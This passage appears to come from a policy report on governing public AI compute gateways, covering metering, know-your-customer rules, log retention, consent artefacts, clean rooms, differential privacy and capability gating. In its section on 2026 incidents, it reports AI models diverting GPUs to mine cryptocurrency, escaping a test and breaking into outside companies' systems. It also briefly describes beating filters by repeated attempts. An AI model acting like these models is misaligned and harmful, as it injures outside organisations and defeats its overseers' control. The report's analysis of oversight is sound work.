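X-Road's signatures identify only organisations. A request can also identify the official who made it, but the organisation fills in that field and the register can't verify it. A public AI gateway would similarly have to rely on a start-up to identify its customers.

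For hosted models, a government could copy most of this design. The start-up and the gateway would each keep a signed copy of every exchange, so neither could later invent or conceal one. X-Road also lets an organisation leave the body of a message out of the log, so the gateway could keep proof of an exchange without storing everyone's prompts. The design would do little for rented GPUs, because their users send no requests through the portal that could be signed.

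### What a meter can find

Regulators often use the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in a model's training as a rough guide to its capabilities. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A computing provider can estimate this number from the customer's bill.

Take a customer who rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

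1,000 × 2,592,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a tenth of the EU threshold. The same cluster would need about 290 days to reach it.

The speed is the least certain number in that calculation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, or roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At that speed, the customer in the example would have done only about half as much computation. A provider can narrow the range by reading the counters on the chips, or it can assume the highest possible speed and treat the result as an upper limit.

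At the faster speed, the 9.318 million GPU-hours sanctioned for the IndiaAI Mission's 237 projects come to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A single project would need three-quarters of that total to reach the EU's threshold, and the average project received less than a hundredth of the compute required. A rule at that level would therefore cover almost no one using the Indian portal. India could set a lower threshold, but it would then be monitoring fairly ordinary models.

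Total hours also don't show whether a customer trained one large model or twenty small ones, or served a finished model to the public. Heim and colleagues suggest telling these activities apart by their patterns of power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments they cite, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers in such experiments mostly ran the jobs themselves, and none of the jobs came from a customer with a reason to hide its work. Even with a 5 per cent error rate, the software would mislabel about 12 of India's 237 projects.

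A customer can also stay under a threshold by dividing the training among several providers, so that each sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring both the total computing power a customer uses and how fast they use it, because very fast use can be suspicious before the total is.

Metering is nearly useless against misuse of a finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one GPU's work. Instructions for a fraud take about as much computation as a recipe of similar length. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that a developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try many times, without adding to its training total. None of the thresholds he reviewed in the EU, the United States and the United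 Kingdom covered inference.

### Checking who the customer is

A regulator also needs to know who is using the computing power. Know-your-customer rules would require computing providers to verify a customer's identity before supplying the service, as banks do before opening an account. Heim and colleagues recommend such rules for customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. There are few such customers, so providers could examine each one closely, including who ultimately owns the company.

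India already has a broad version. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to keep customers' validated names, addresses, contact numbers and stated purposes for at least five years, to help it investigate cyberattacks. The order applies equally to a small website and a large training run. Customers can fake the stated purpose as easily as they can on an application for GPU time. Several VPN providers removed their servers from India rather than comply.

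A US presidential order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, called for reports to the government when foreign customers trained large AI models. The department combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024 (Justia, 2024). Providers would have had to set up a customer identification programme and make sure their foreign resellers had one too, according to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

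The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems to have stalled. It was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI laws, copied it in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump had by then revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order survived, and a March presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still listed it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The department could therefore revive the identity checks without waiting for Congress.

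The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not read its powers as covering cloud services. The bill of that name would extend those powers to cover them. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports, and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that closing the gap also requires cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks.

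The bureau instead attached the checks to chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes similar conditions in individual deals with other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security went further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres, chip factories outside the United States and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies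 with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing such computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers re-exports and transfers within other countries. An Indian supplier that runs IndiaAI portal jobs in part of its data centre and rents the rest to foreign customers may therefore have to check those customers under American law, whatever the portal requires. The check concerns nationality and ownership, so an Indian forger would pass it.

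Identity is harder to check when the service is a finished model, because there are many customers and each request is small. DeBardeleben writes that when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in 2026, the company briefly suspended both for everybody because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Its customers had accounts, but those were not enough to apply the rule.

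### How long the records last

As part of a study of controls on inference, Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four metered tokens for each request and tied requests to an authenticated account, though he stresses that this authentication falls short of a full know-your-customer check.

The providers differed more in how they logged content. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Customers could ask OpenAI to leave their content out of those logs or to retain no data at all. The standard period on Google's Vertex AI service was 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Google could also write requests and answers to a customer-owned database, which made the customer responsible for keeping them.

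Short retention periods protect privacy, and India's Supreme Court limited the retention of Aadhaar authentication records for that reason. But they also require investigations to begin quickly. If a provider kept content for only 30 days, the police in the forged letters case would have about that long to trace the account and request its content.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their suppliers and users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't generally require full transcripts. It is most specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked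 the result.

These duties do not apply yet. *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) gives the original date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

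The logging duty applies to the finished system and its use, so a public supercomputer centre does not take it on merely by renting out machines. If a benefits office builds a high-risk system on such a machine, the office and its supplier, who know what the system's answers are for, must keep the logs. A ministry that wanted the logs kept at the access layer instead would have to add its own requirement.

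### Whether logs led to faster discovery in 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had got out of control during training or testing. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, Justin Philip Flores uses these disclosures to roughly compare how long the companies took to notice.

A model being trained at Alibaba diverted GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. According to the company's account, published around the start of the year, the "first signal" came from security monitoring rather than training metrics. Staff investigated after an ordinary cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations.

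On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of three outside companies, starting in April. It had the transcripts on its servers the whole time but reviewed its logs only in late July, after OpenAI had reported a similar incident.

In the OpenAI incident, an agent escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. The reconstruction is a good argument for recording what agents do, but it came too late to prevent the break-in.

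The logs were valuable for establishing what had happened, but there is little sign that keeping them made discovery faster. At Alibaba, a program checked the traffic as it passed and raised an alarm, while nobody at Anthropic had set up an equivalent check on the records that mattered. The comparison is loose, because cryptocurrency mining produces unusual traffic that a firewall is good at spotting, whereas an intrusion during a hacking test may look much like the test itself. Three incidents at different companies are not enough to separate the effect of the monitoring from the effect of what the models did.

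The Anthropic case also shows the risk of deleting records too soon. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 or 60 days, the April records would have been gone by the time anyone looked. A 90-day limit might have preserved them, depending on the exact dates, and the EU's six months would have been enough.

Flores wants to put the checking into a protocol that every AI provider must use. He compares this to the fight against spam, in which large email companies began to refuse messages from senders who did not authenticate themselves, and the rest of the industry followed. He suggests that governments apply similar pressure by buying AI services only from providers that follow the protocol. He has written a draft standard of this kind and discloses his interest in it.

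A state that runs its own gateway could adopt such a rule sooner than most. But email authentication establishes which domain sent a message, and many scammers register a domain and authenticate it correctly. Flores acknowledges that a firewall would detect nothing unusual when a chatbot persuades a child to confide in it instead of her parents. To detect that, software at the gateway would have to analyze the conversation and assess whether it is harmful.

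## Consent to the use of data

The second proposed control is consent. People should probably be asked before software at a public gateway reads their conversations. In the strictest form of this control, the access layer would refuse any use of personal data without a consent artefact, which is a signed, machine-readable record of who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long.

### Whose consent

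Suppose a landlord pastes a prospective tenant's bank statement into a chatbot on a public gateway and asks whether she will pay her rent on time. The landlord is the user. The developer trained the model on the records of thousands of borrowers who have never heard of the landlord. The tenant may be refused the flat because of the chatbot's answer.

The landlord is easy to reach. If he has his own account, the gateway can show him its terms, record his agreement and block his requests until he agrees. If he uses a start-up's app, the start-up would have to collect his agreement and send the gateway proof of it.

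Whether a consent artefact can cover the tenant depends on how her bank statement was supplied. If the landlord had requested it from her bank through a system like Account Aggregator, the bank would have needed her consent before releasing it. But he pasted it in, and the gateway cannot tell whether she agreed. Even without a statement, the model could estimate her reliability from her job and address, using patterns learned from other people's data. She never agreed to that estimate, and the system has no step for requesting her consent.

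An artefact can reach the borrowers only if the organisation that holds their records knows who they are. A bank knows its borrowers, but a company that copied its training data from the web mostly doesn't know whose data it holds. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts that notifying each person in such data may be "objectively impossible", according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). Companies must still justify this claim case by case, and the Board thinks it would probably fail for targeted collection from a closed group of 5,000 people.

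Most of India's public AI programme has no step yet at which consent could be checked. The portal that rents out GPUs does not receive the training data, and AIKosh, the national dataset repository, requires permission from the organisation that contributed a dataset but not from the people whose data it contains.

The law doesn't always require consent. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows organisations to process personal data with consent or for one of a closed list of "legitimate uses" (Anandan, 2026, *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*). The list covers much of what the state does, and the Act also permits exemptions for research and statistics, subject to conditions. A gateway that demanded a consent artefact for every use would therefore be stricter than the law. One that followed the law would need to identify the legal ground each user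 relied on, usually from the user's own unverified statement.

### An Account Aggregator consent, step by step

Account Aggregator already runs on consent artefacts. Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of her bank statements.

The lender sends a request to the loan applicant's aggregator. The request lists the kinds of record the lender wants, the dates they should cover, the purpose (a code from a short list), how often the lender will fetch the records and how long it will keep them. The aggregator's app shows the applicant these terms. She chooses which accounts to include and approves or rejects the request. She generally can't edit the terms, and if she rejects them she may have to look for a loan elsewhere.

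If she approves, the aggregator writes the terms into an artefact, signs it with its cryptographic key and sends it to her bank. Anyone who later altered a date in the artefact would invalidate the signature.

To collect the statements, the lender sends a data request that refers to the consent artefact and includes a fresh encryption key. The aggregator forwards the request to the bank, which checks the signature, confirms that the consent is still in force and makes sure that the request covers no more than the customer approved. The bank then encrypts the statements so that only the lender can read them, and sends them back through the aggregator.

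The artefact sets two time limits. After the consent's end date, the aggregator and the bank refuse new requests. The "data life" limits how long the lender may keep the statements it already has. When the data life runs out, the lender has to delete them itself, because nobody outside the lender can.

Revocation has the same weakness. If the shopkeeper cancels her consent in the app, the aggregator notifies the bank and the lender and blocks later requests, but the lender still has any statements it already fetched.

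| Term in the artefact | Example | What holds the lender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One current account | The bank sends nothing else |
| Kind of record | Transactions | The bank sends nothing else |
| Period covered | May to October 2026 | The bank sends nothing else |
| Number of fetches | One | The aggregator and the bank refuse a second |
| End of consent | 30 November 2026 | The aggregator and the bank refuse later requests |
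| Purpose | Deciding on a loan | Law, contract and audits |
| Data life | Three months | Law, contract and audits |

The protocol therefore enforces the terms on access but not those on use. iSPIRT, the volunteer group behind the design, describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which aggregators collect consent and the institutions that receive the data enforce it, under the oversight of the wider system. In practice, the lender enforces the terms of use on itself. iSPIRT also writes that a person can "seamlessly revoke access to a bank statement", but this is true only of statements the lender hasn't fetched yet.

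The finance ministry counted a little over 112 million people who had linked accounts to the system by its fourth anniversary in September 2025. That figure doesn't show how many of them understood what they later approved. To find out, researchers would have to ask borrowers what they had shared and for how long, perhaps a day after they gave approval.

Experiments on online consent are discouraging. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. An Account Aggregator request is much shorter than those terms, so borrowers may do better. But someone who needs money today has a strong reason to press "approve" without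 reading. iSPIRT acknowledges that repeated requests cause consent fatigue.

### Private Inferencing and the clean room

One way to deal with the lender's leftover copy is to never give the lender a readable copy. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes a system designed to do this. The system extends Account Aggregator's design, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), from data transfer to the computation that follows.

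The computation takes place in a confidential clean room, a hardware-isolated environment that can process data without its operator seeing it. Recent processors can encrypt a region of memory with keys that stay inside the chip, so a data-centre administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. In slides, Microsoft (2022) called such rooms the "next evolution of DEPA" and added software that intercepts everything entering or leaving the room and checks it against a policy.

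Someone sending data to a clean room needs to know that the room is genuine and which program it is running. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code, like the hashes that protect a log, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed evidence is called an attestation. The sender, or someone the sender trusts, compares the hash with that of the approved program.

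In the first deployment, a financial technology company wanted to know whether its customers already had accounts at a large commercial bank. iSPIRT names neither firm. For each customer, the company encrypts details such as a mobile number and tax number with a public key. The key comes from a service run by Samyog, a not-for-profit set up for this purpose. The encrypted details go to a clean room at the bank, which already contains the bank's customer list.

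Before it can read the details, the program in the clean room must send an attestation to Samyog's key service. If the hash matches code that Samyog has approved, the service releases the decryption key in a form that only that clean room can use. The program then decrypts the details, looks for a match, answers yes or no and keeps nothing.

The fixed format of the answer is important because a dishonest programmer could hide the phone number in a free-text reply. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for that.

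The developers report over 2 million of these look-ups in the first two weeks, 99 per cent of which took less than 100 milliseconds. That averages fewer than two a second, although real traffic comes in bursts. Their figures suggest that encryption and attestation add little delay to a simple task. But searching a customer list is a much smaller job than running a large language model, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a public AI gateway.

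They also don't show how well the system protects privacy. Every "yes" reveals that a person banks there. If the company could submit any phone numbers it liked, it could submit a million and pick out the bank's customers, even if the clean room worked as intended. To prevent this, the program would need to check a consent artefact for each query, or someone would have to limit the queries.

An attestation also doesn't show whether the approved program is well written. If Samyog's reviewers miss a flaw, the chip will still attest to the flawed program. The arrangement depends on a few foreign chip makers too.

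Physical access is a more immediate worry. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including some used to sign attestations. Both companies exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. In iSPIRT's design, however, the institution that must not see the data may host the clean room, so its staff can open the server cabinet. A bank probably won't attach probes to its servers because it could lose its licence, but a less reputable host might.

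### DEPA for AI Training

Account Aggregator and Private Inferencing handle one person's records at a time. To train a model, a developer may need the records of millions of people, and asking each of them for consent is slow and expensive. India's electronics ministry has proposed a different scheme, DEPA for AI Training.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) launched a draft handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026, according to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) had reported the unveiling the evening before. The framework, which the ministry prepared with iSPIRT, covers bulk data from which hospitals, banks and public agencies have removed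 the obvious identifiers. The institution agrees to the use of the data, and the scheme does not require a consent artefact from each person in it.

iSPIRT illustrates the scheme with three drug companies that have each tested treatments for the same rare disease on a few hundred patients. None has enough data to train a good model of who responds to treatment. The companies don't want to show one another their results, and each patient agreed to share data only with the company that ran the trial. Many of the patients are no longer reachable.

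An intermediary called a data collaborative draws up an electronic contract, which the companies sign digitally. The contract specifies which datasets the developer may use, for what purpose, on what privacy terms and at what price. Each company encrypts its data and uploads it to a clean room, where the data stays encrypted until software has checked the conditions of the contract. The clean room then joins the datasets and trains the model. Only the model and the logs leave the clean room, and only the authorised developer can decrypt the model.

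At the launch, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said that under DEPA "the model travels to the data". In the drug example, the data also travels, though encrypted, so the companies give up some custody of it in exchange for a technical guarantee.

The contract is "executable", in iSPIRT's word, so software can act on some of its terms. A computer can verify a signature, a dataset's identifier, an expiry date or the hash of a training program. A restriction such as "for cancer research only" is harder to check, because the clean room can ensure that the developer runs the approved program, but not that the developer will use the resulting model only for cancer research.

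The last part of the design is a provenance record, which iSPIRT calls the AI Chain. Each dataset gets an identifier, and a record of signatures, attestations and processing steps connects it to the models trained on it. Hash chains make the record hard to rewrite. iSPIRT would also link a person's identifier to their data and consent artefact, which would be useful if the person later objected. But the same link would give an intruder the means to re-identify people in supposedly de-identified data. iSPIRT suggests tracking metadata instead of raw data and restricting access to the records, which reduces the risk, but somebody would still control the link.

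Much of this is at an early stage. A README for iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the sample code for the clean room, warns that the code is unfinished and "should not be used in production". Three of its five demonstrations (on COVID-19, brain tumours and credit risk) apply differential privacy, and the other two use standard image collections with no personal data. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) says the government plans pilots in finance and healthcare. The handbook also says the framework could help add $500 billion to India's economy by 2030, but that forecast is about AI in general and was made before the pilots had produced any results.

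### A privacy budget

Removing names does not make a dataset safe, because someone can often match the remaining details, such as age, district and date of admission, with another source. The handbook warns that "simple anonymization won't work", Business Standard reports. A clean room only partly solves this, because it keeps people from reading the data, but a model may still memorise some of the records and repeat them later.

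Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one person. Take a procedure M that includes some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a certain person's records and the other does not. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

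Pr means "the probability that". The person's presence can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have tuberculosis. The true number is 412 and the hospital chooses ε = 0.5. One patient can change the count by at most one, so a standard method adds random noise with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The published number might be 409 or 414. The typical error is about 3, which is enough to hide any one patient.

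If the hospital answers the same question ten times with fresh noise, however, a reader can average the answers, and the typical error falls to about 0.9, which begins to expose the individual patient. Each answer therefore reduces privacy a little, and the hospital needs a limit, called a privacy budget, on the total loss across all answers.

The simplest way to track total privacy loss is basic composition, which adds up the epsilons and the deltas. Ten runs, each with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, give a total of ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001.

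The next table shows what that means for a snooper who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular patient is in the data. The figures are the most the snooper could learn, ignoring δ.

| Runs at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Odds can grow by up to | Snooper's belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
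| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

An attacker learns little from one run, but after ten runs the privacy guarantee no longer rules out the attacker being nearly certain. A real attacker would usually be less certain than that, but the guaranteed protection is weak.

Better accounting helps when a job consists of many small steps, as neural network training does. A hundred steps at ε = 0.05 also add up to 5 under basic composition, but a more refined theorem lowers the total to about 2.7 and adds 0.00001 to δ. For ten runs at 0.5, the same theorem gives a higher total than simple addition, so the total stays at 5.

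In a clean room, the privacy budget can be a protocol-level requirement. If the contract sets a limit of 5, the software can block any run that would exceed it. But people have to choose the limit. A higher limit means less noise and a more accurate model, which the developer wants and may pay for. The hospital has reasons to care about its patients' privacy, but the patients don't take part in the negotiation.

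A patient may also appear in more than one dataset. If three hospitals each hold her records and each allows a total of 5, her total could reach 15. To notice this, somebody would have to track her across the hospitals using the identifiers they removed to protect her.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Suppose a patient consents to training and later changes her mind. The hospital can delete her record from the dataset, but the developer can't easily remove its influence from the trained model, because training spreads that influence over possibly billions of parameters. iSPIRT calls machine unlearning an unsolved problem except by retraining the model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars.

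Indian companies already face this problem. Kawale and Aryan (2025) reported in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* that the new data protection rules would force companies to remove training data for which they had no consent. Experts told them that a company could delete such data from its repositories without making an already trained model less efficient. The model works as well as before because it keeps what it learned from the data, and the patient objected to the model having learned it.

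Developers can reduce the retraining needed when someone withdraws consent by training several smaller models on separate slices of the data and combining their answers. Only the model trained on that person's data then needs retraining. The combined model is usually somewhat less accurate than a single model trained on all the data, and few developers of large language models would accept that.

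Differential privacy partly addresses the problem of a person withdrawing consent after a model has been trained. If the total ε is 0.5, the model is already close to what it would have been without that person's data, so withdrawal would change little. If the total is 5, this argument is weak. In either case, the clean room can check a consent artefact before each new training run and leave out the data of anyone who has withdrawn. This removes them from the next version of the model, though not from the current one.

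### The Canadian stroke registry

iSPIRT's best evidence against relying on consent comes from Canada. iSPIRT says that in 2004 the Canadian Stroke Network required hospitals to get each patient's consent before adding their records to a national registry, and that participation collapsed. Of the patients who consented, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of the others. iSPIRT fears that medical data in India would similarly leave out the poorest patients if every rural clinic had to collect consent.

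The death rates match those in the original study, *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Jack Tu and colleagues, 2004), but the rest of the story needs some correction. The hospitals enrolled the patients in 2001 and 2002, and the registry asked for consent from the start, so participation could not have collapsed from an earlier level. Nurses enrolled 39 per cent of eligible patients in the first phase and 51 per cent in the second.

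Still, with enrolment at those levels, the death rate for all eligible patients would have been between 14 and 16 per cent, at least twice the rate in the registry. A model trained on the registry would have greatly underestimated the risk of dying from a stroke.

But a patient who dies within a day or loses the power of speech can't sign a form, so part of the gap must come from people who never had the chance to say yes or no. The study is therefore better evidence against asking for signatures in a stroke ward than against giving patients a choice. Tu and colleagues argued for waiving consent in minimal-risk observational research, which is a narrower category than training commercial AI.

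As a middle course, hospitals could include everyone by default and let people opt out. England does this for research and planning, and only about one patient in twenty has opted out. This approach would avoid most of the distortion, and a hospital could apply the opt-outs before it removes the names. Singapore's new rules are weaker. They require companies to tell customers when they use personal data for AI training, but don't require them to offer an opt-out (Lee, 2026, *When must firms inform customers about using their personal data*).

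Differential privacy can also work against the patients iSPIRT wants to include. The noise it adds to hide individuals also tends to blur small groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy most for groups that were already rare in the data. Rural patients could be in the dataset and still get a model that works poorly for them.

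### The handbook's critics

iSPIRT published a reply to critics soon after the launch. It doesn't name them, and it gives their objections in its own words, which may not be the words the critics would choose.

One complaint is that DEPA began as a system of individual consent and has now dropped it. iSPIRT answers that DEPA was never meant to stop at consent. It cites a 2020 discussion paper in which NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had already said that "consent alone cannot be the only backstop". *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, by Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, likewise presents the training scheme as an addition to privacy laws. This reply is partly fair, but in the drug example the other safeguards replace consent rather than add to it.

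iSPIRT goes further elsewhere and writes that clean rooms eliminate "the need for consent specifically for data sharing". No chip can settle that, because it is a question of law. India's Act covers data about identifiable people. The drug companies could argue that their de-identified records fall outside it, but the handbook's own warning about anonymisation weakens that argument. Otherwise they would need an exemption or one of the legitimate uses. iSPIRT does say that nobody should dispense with consent where the law requires it, so the dispute is really about when that is.

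Critics also said the design wasn't new, pointing to Finland's health-data authority Findata, the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service, and a brain-tumour project led by Penn Medicine in which 71 institutions trained a model without pooling their scans. iSPIRT replies that UPI didn't invent QR codes either. It says the Penn project took years of bespoke legal agreements, and that a standard contract would spare the next group most of that work. This seems right, and novelty has little to do with safety. The older systems are more useful as evidence, since they have users and no results have been reported yet from India's pilots.

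iSPIRT's weakest answer is to the objection that the handbook benefits institutions and model builders but overlooks the people whose records make up the data. It replies that one person's record is worth almost nothing alone, but that data collaboratives could bargain for many people at once and share the proceeds. However, the collaboratives it describes sign agreements with data providers, collect money from developers and distribute it to the providers. It expects most of them to be for-profit companies. In the drug example, the providers are the three companies. The patients may get better treatments sooner, but they have no say in the agreements and no share of the money. The technology allows a collaborative to give them both but does not require it.

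### Harms after training

Once a model leaves the clean room, most of these controls stop working. India's AI governance guidelines concede that DEPA's approach does little about harms after training. iSPIRT says the AI Chain isn't meant to judge bias, safety or truth, and acknowledges that people outside the chain can ignore its rules.

Consent and privacy safeguards for the training data would not be enough to protect the prospective tenant. Suppose every borrower in the data had consented, the clean room had leaked nothing and the total ε was tiny. The model could still have learned that people from her neighbourhood tend to pay late, because that pattern spans thousands of people and doesn't depend on any one of them. If the landlord asked about her and the model gave a discouraging answer, she could lose the flat. Protecting her would require limits on what landlords can ask a finished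 model or do with its answers.

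## Limiting who can reach which capabilities

Capability gating would let a public gateway restrict what people can do with a model or a computer according to who they are, what they ask or how much they use. Unlike logging, it is meant to stop harmful requests, but it may also stop honest ones.

### Gating by person, by request and by quantity

Suppose a public gateway hosts a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital could use it to find and fix flaws in its patient-records system, but a ransomware gang could use it to find those flaws first.

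The gateway could offer flaw-finding only to people who work in security. It would have to verify who holds the account, whether their credentials are genuine, and whether the account holder is the person now typing. It wouldn't have to read any requests, but credentials don't show what someone intends to do.

Gating by request means that software checks each prompt and answer and blocks those that a written policy prohibits, such as a request for a working attack. This works without identifying the user, but the software must be able to read the text and have enough context to interpret it.

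Gating by quantity, through quotas and rate limits, most closely resembles UPI's daily limit. The gateway needs only an accurate count of requests and some assurance that one person doesn't hold many accounts. A quota can stop someone from searching thousands of programs for flaws, but it does little to prevent harm that a single answer could enable.

Quotas also make it harder to get past a filter by repeated attempts. Suppose a filter lets through one bad request in 1,000 at random. A script with unlimited attempts would succeed after about 1,000 tries, perhaps within the hour. With a limit of 100 requests a day, it would need about ten days. If the gateway suspends an account after five blocked requests, that account has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a bad request through. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal.

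Without access to prompts, the IndiaAI portal can gate only by person and by quantity.

### Admission to public computing programmes

The Indian, American, European and British programmes all decide who may use their machines and for how long. In 2025 their terms were roughly as follows.

| Programme | Who could apply | Review and size |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | Start-ups, small firms, academics, students, public bodies | Approval project by project |
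| NAIRR pilot | US-based researchers and teachers at universities, non-profits and public bodies, and small firms with federal grants | Reviewers read a short proposal |
| EU AI Factories (route for industry) | Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms | Quick check up to 5,000 GPU-hours, a closer one up to 50,000, a full evaluation above that |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK-based researchers and companies | Short application for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, competitive calls for more |

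The reviewers mostly judge whether a project is worthwhile and suits the machine, and whether the team can carry it out. The centres that run the machines add their own rules on acceptable use. Typically, users may not share accounts, break the law or run work outside the approved project, and the centre can suspend anyone who does. Projects usually have to report their results at the end.

None of the four appears to restrict access based on dangerous capabilities. An applicant doesn't have to show, for example, that a planned model could not help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen. A reviewer could reject a proposal that looked alarming, and the ban on illegal use covers deliberate criminals. But the reviewer judges the proposal before any model has been trained, and after approval the user can run a different program.

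The quotas exclude very large training runs, but adapting an existing model takes far less computation. At the chip speed assumed earlier for metering (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second), 50,000 GPU-hours come to 7.2 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of new text would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 20 minutes on one GPU. A quota low enough to prevent this would also rule out almost all useful research.

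### Trusted access at the AI companies

AI companies can control access more finely because they host their own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI began in April 2026 to focus less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets the sensitive capabilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It verifies only the account holders who want the extra capabilities, and checks each account once.

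OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to a request depends on the account. In one example, a user asks for working code that exploits a published flaw in widely used web software. On an ordinary account, the system flags the conversation, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. On a verified account, the model writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on. When the user then asks to run it against a live website, that model declines, but a more permissive one, reserved for a smaller group, writes the tool and tests it on a practice server. OpenAI said its safeguards for verified users still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

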